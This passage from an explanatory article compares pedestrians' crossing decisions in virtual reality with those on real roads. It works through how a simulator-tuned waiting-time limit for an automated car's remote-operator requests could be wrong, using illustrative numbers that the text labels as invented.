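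Novelty probably contributed too. Half the participants had never worn a headset, and another third had worn one only once. The researchers think participants watched the car for longer partly out of curiosity. Some also didn't hear its engine. The researchers recommend practice with virtual traffic before the measured runs, which would show how much of the gap comes from inexperience.

Knowing they were in an experiment affected people in both settings, so it can't easily explain the difference between the settings, though it could make both differ from an ordinary street. After the road experiment, 24 of the 32 participants were more confident about dealing with an automated car as pedestrians. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality study of lights and displays on cars, acknowledges that repeated trials may have made its traffic more predictable than real traffic. Random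 ordering spreads learning from repetition evenly across the conditions but doesn't remove it.

### Do other studies find the same gap?

*Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* compared crossing decisions on a test track, in a headset and in a CAVE, a room whose walls are screens. People accepted fewer gaps and started crossing later in both simulators than on the track. This supports the Alcalá finding of later decisions and suggests that the headset alone doesn't cause the delay. The car's speed significantly affected which gaps people accepted in the simulators, but not on the track.

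The gap may not be general. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, cites research in which people estimated a vehicle's arrival time consistently in video simulations and in real life. It also cites early browser-based experiments in which walking behaviour closely matched real-world data. But someone can judge correctly that a car is four seconds away and still be slower to step out in front of it, so accurate estimates don't rule out the gap found in Alcalá.

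Other researchers rely on questionnaires to show that their virtual scenes produce realistic behaviour. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) reports that participants rated their immersion at 5.9 out of 7. The Alcalá participants gave an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 for feeling that they were really at a crosswalk, but they still behaved differently in virtual reality than on the road. A waiting time measured in a convincing virtual scene may therefore not hold on the street.

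### A waiting-time trigger tuned in the wrong place

Suppose a car has stopped for the woman at the kerb, and its request policy is to ask a remote operator if she hasn't started to cross within a set time. The designer accepts needless requests about 5% of the people who would have crossed anyway. If their decision times follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and spread *σ*, the time limit is

$$T = \mu + 1.645\,\sigma$$

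The Alcalá comparison gives no average decision times in seconds, so the times below are invented. They follow its general pattern, with a gap only when the light is off.

| | Mean in virtual reality | Mean on the road | Spread in both | Limit tuned in virtual reality | Correct limit for the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No light | 4.0 s | 3.0 s | 1.2 s | 6.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Light | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.9 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |

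Without the light, the car asks for help one second too late. If the woman doesn't intend to cross and the operator takes seven seconds to answer, the car waits 13 seconds instead of 12, which hardly matters.

Trying to correct the error could do more harm. Suppose the designer learns that people take a second longer in virtual reality and subtracts a second from every limit. This corrects the limit for the car without a light. But the car with a light now asks for help after 3 seconds, when 29% of the people who are about to cross are still standing at the kerb. It sends almost six times as many needless requests about them as the designer intended, which delays answers to other cars.

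The waiting time also affects the ADS's estimate of whether she will cross. Suppose half the people at this kerb mean to cross, the light is off, and the woman hasn't moved for five seconds. With the virtual-reality times, 20% of those who will cross would still be waiting, and Bayes' rule puts the chance that she will cross at 17%. With the road times, only 5% would still be waiting, and the chance that she will cross is about 5%. The car tuned in virtual reality is too cautious here. A car tuned in a simulator where people decide sooner than on the road would underestimate the chance that she is about to step out, which is much more dangerous.

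Eighteen people are also too few to set such a limit, because it depends on the slowest 5% of those who cross, and 5% of 18 is less than one person. *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real*, which matched a virtual scene to a real road, found that each participant moved consistently but differed substantially from the others. The slowest person in a small group could therefore shift the limit by seconds.

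A safer method is to take the timing from the street and use virtual reality to compare designs. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, did something similar for a car that decides when to display a signal to a pedestrian. They set the car's decision rule using drone footage of 275 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at junctions without traffic lights, then tested the signal in virtual reality. But the filmed pedestrians were dealing with ordinary traffic, and people may hesitate longer when the driver's seat is empty.

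A robotaxi company could avoid that problem by using recordings from its own cars, but it would have to separate out the encounters in which an operator answered. If the operator says "not crossing" and the car drives off after eight seconds, the recording shows only that the woman waited at least eight seconds. Leaving such cases out would remove many of the slowest pedestrians from the data and make the limit too short.
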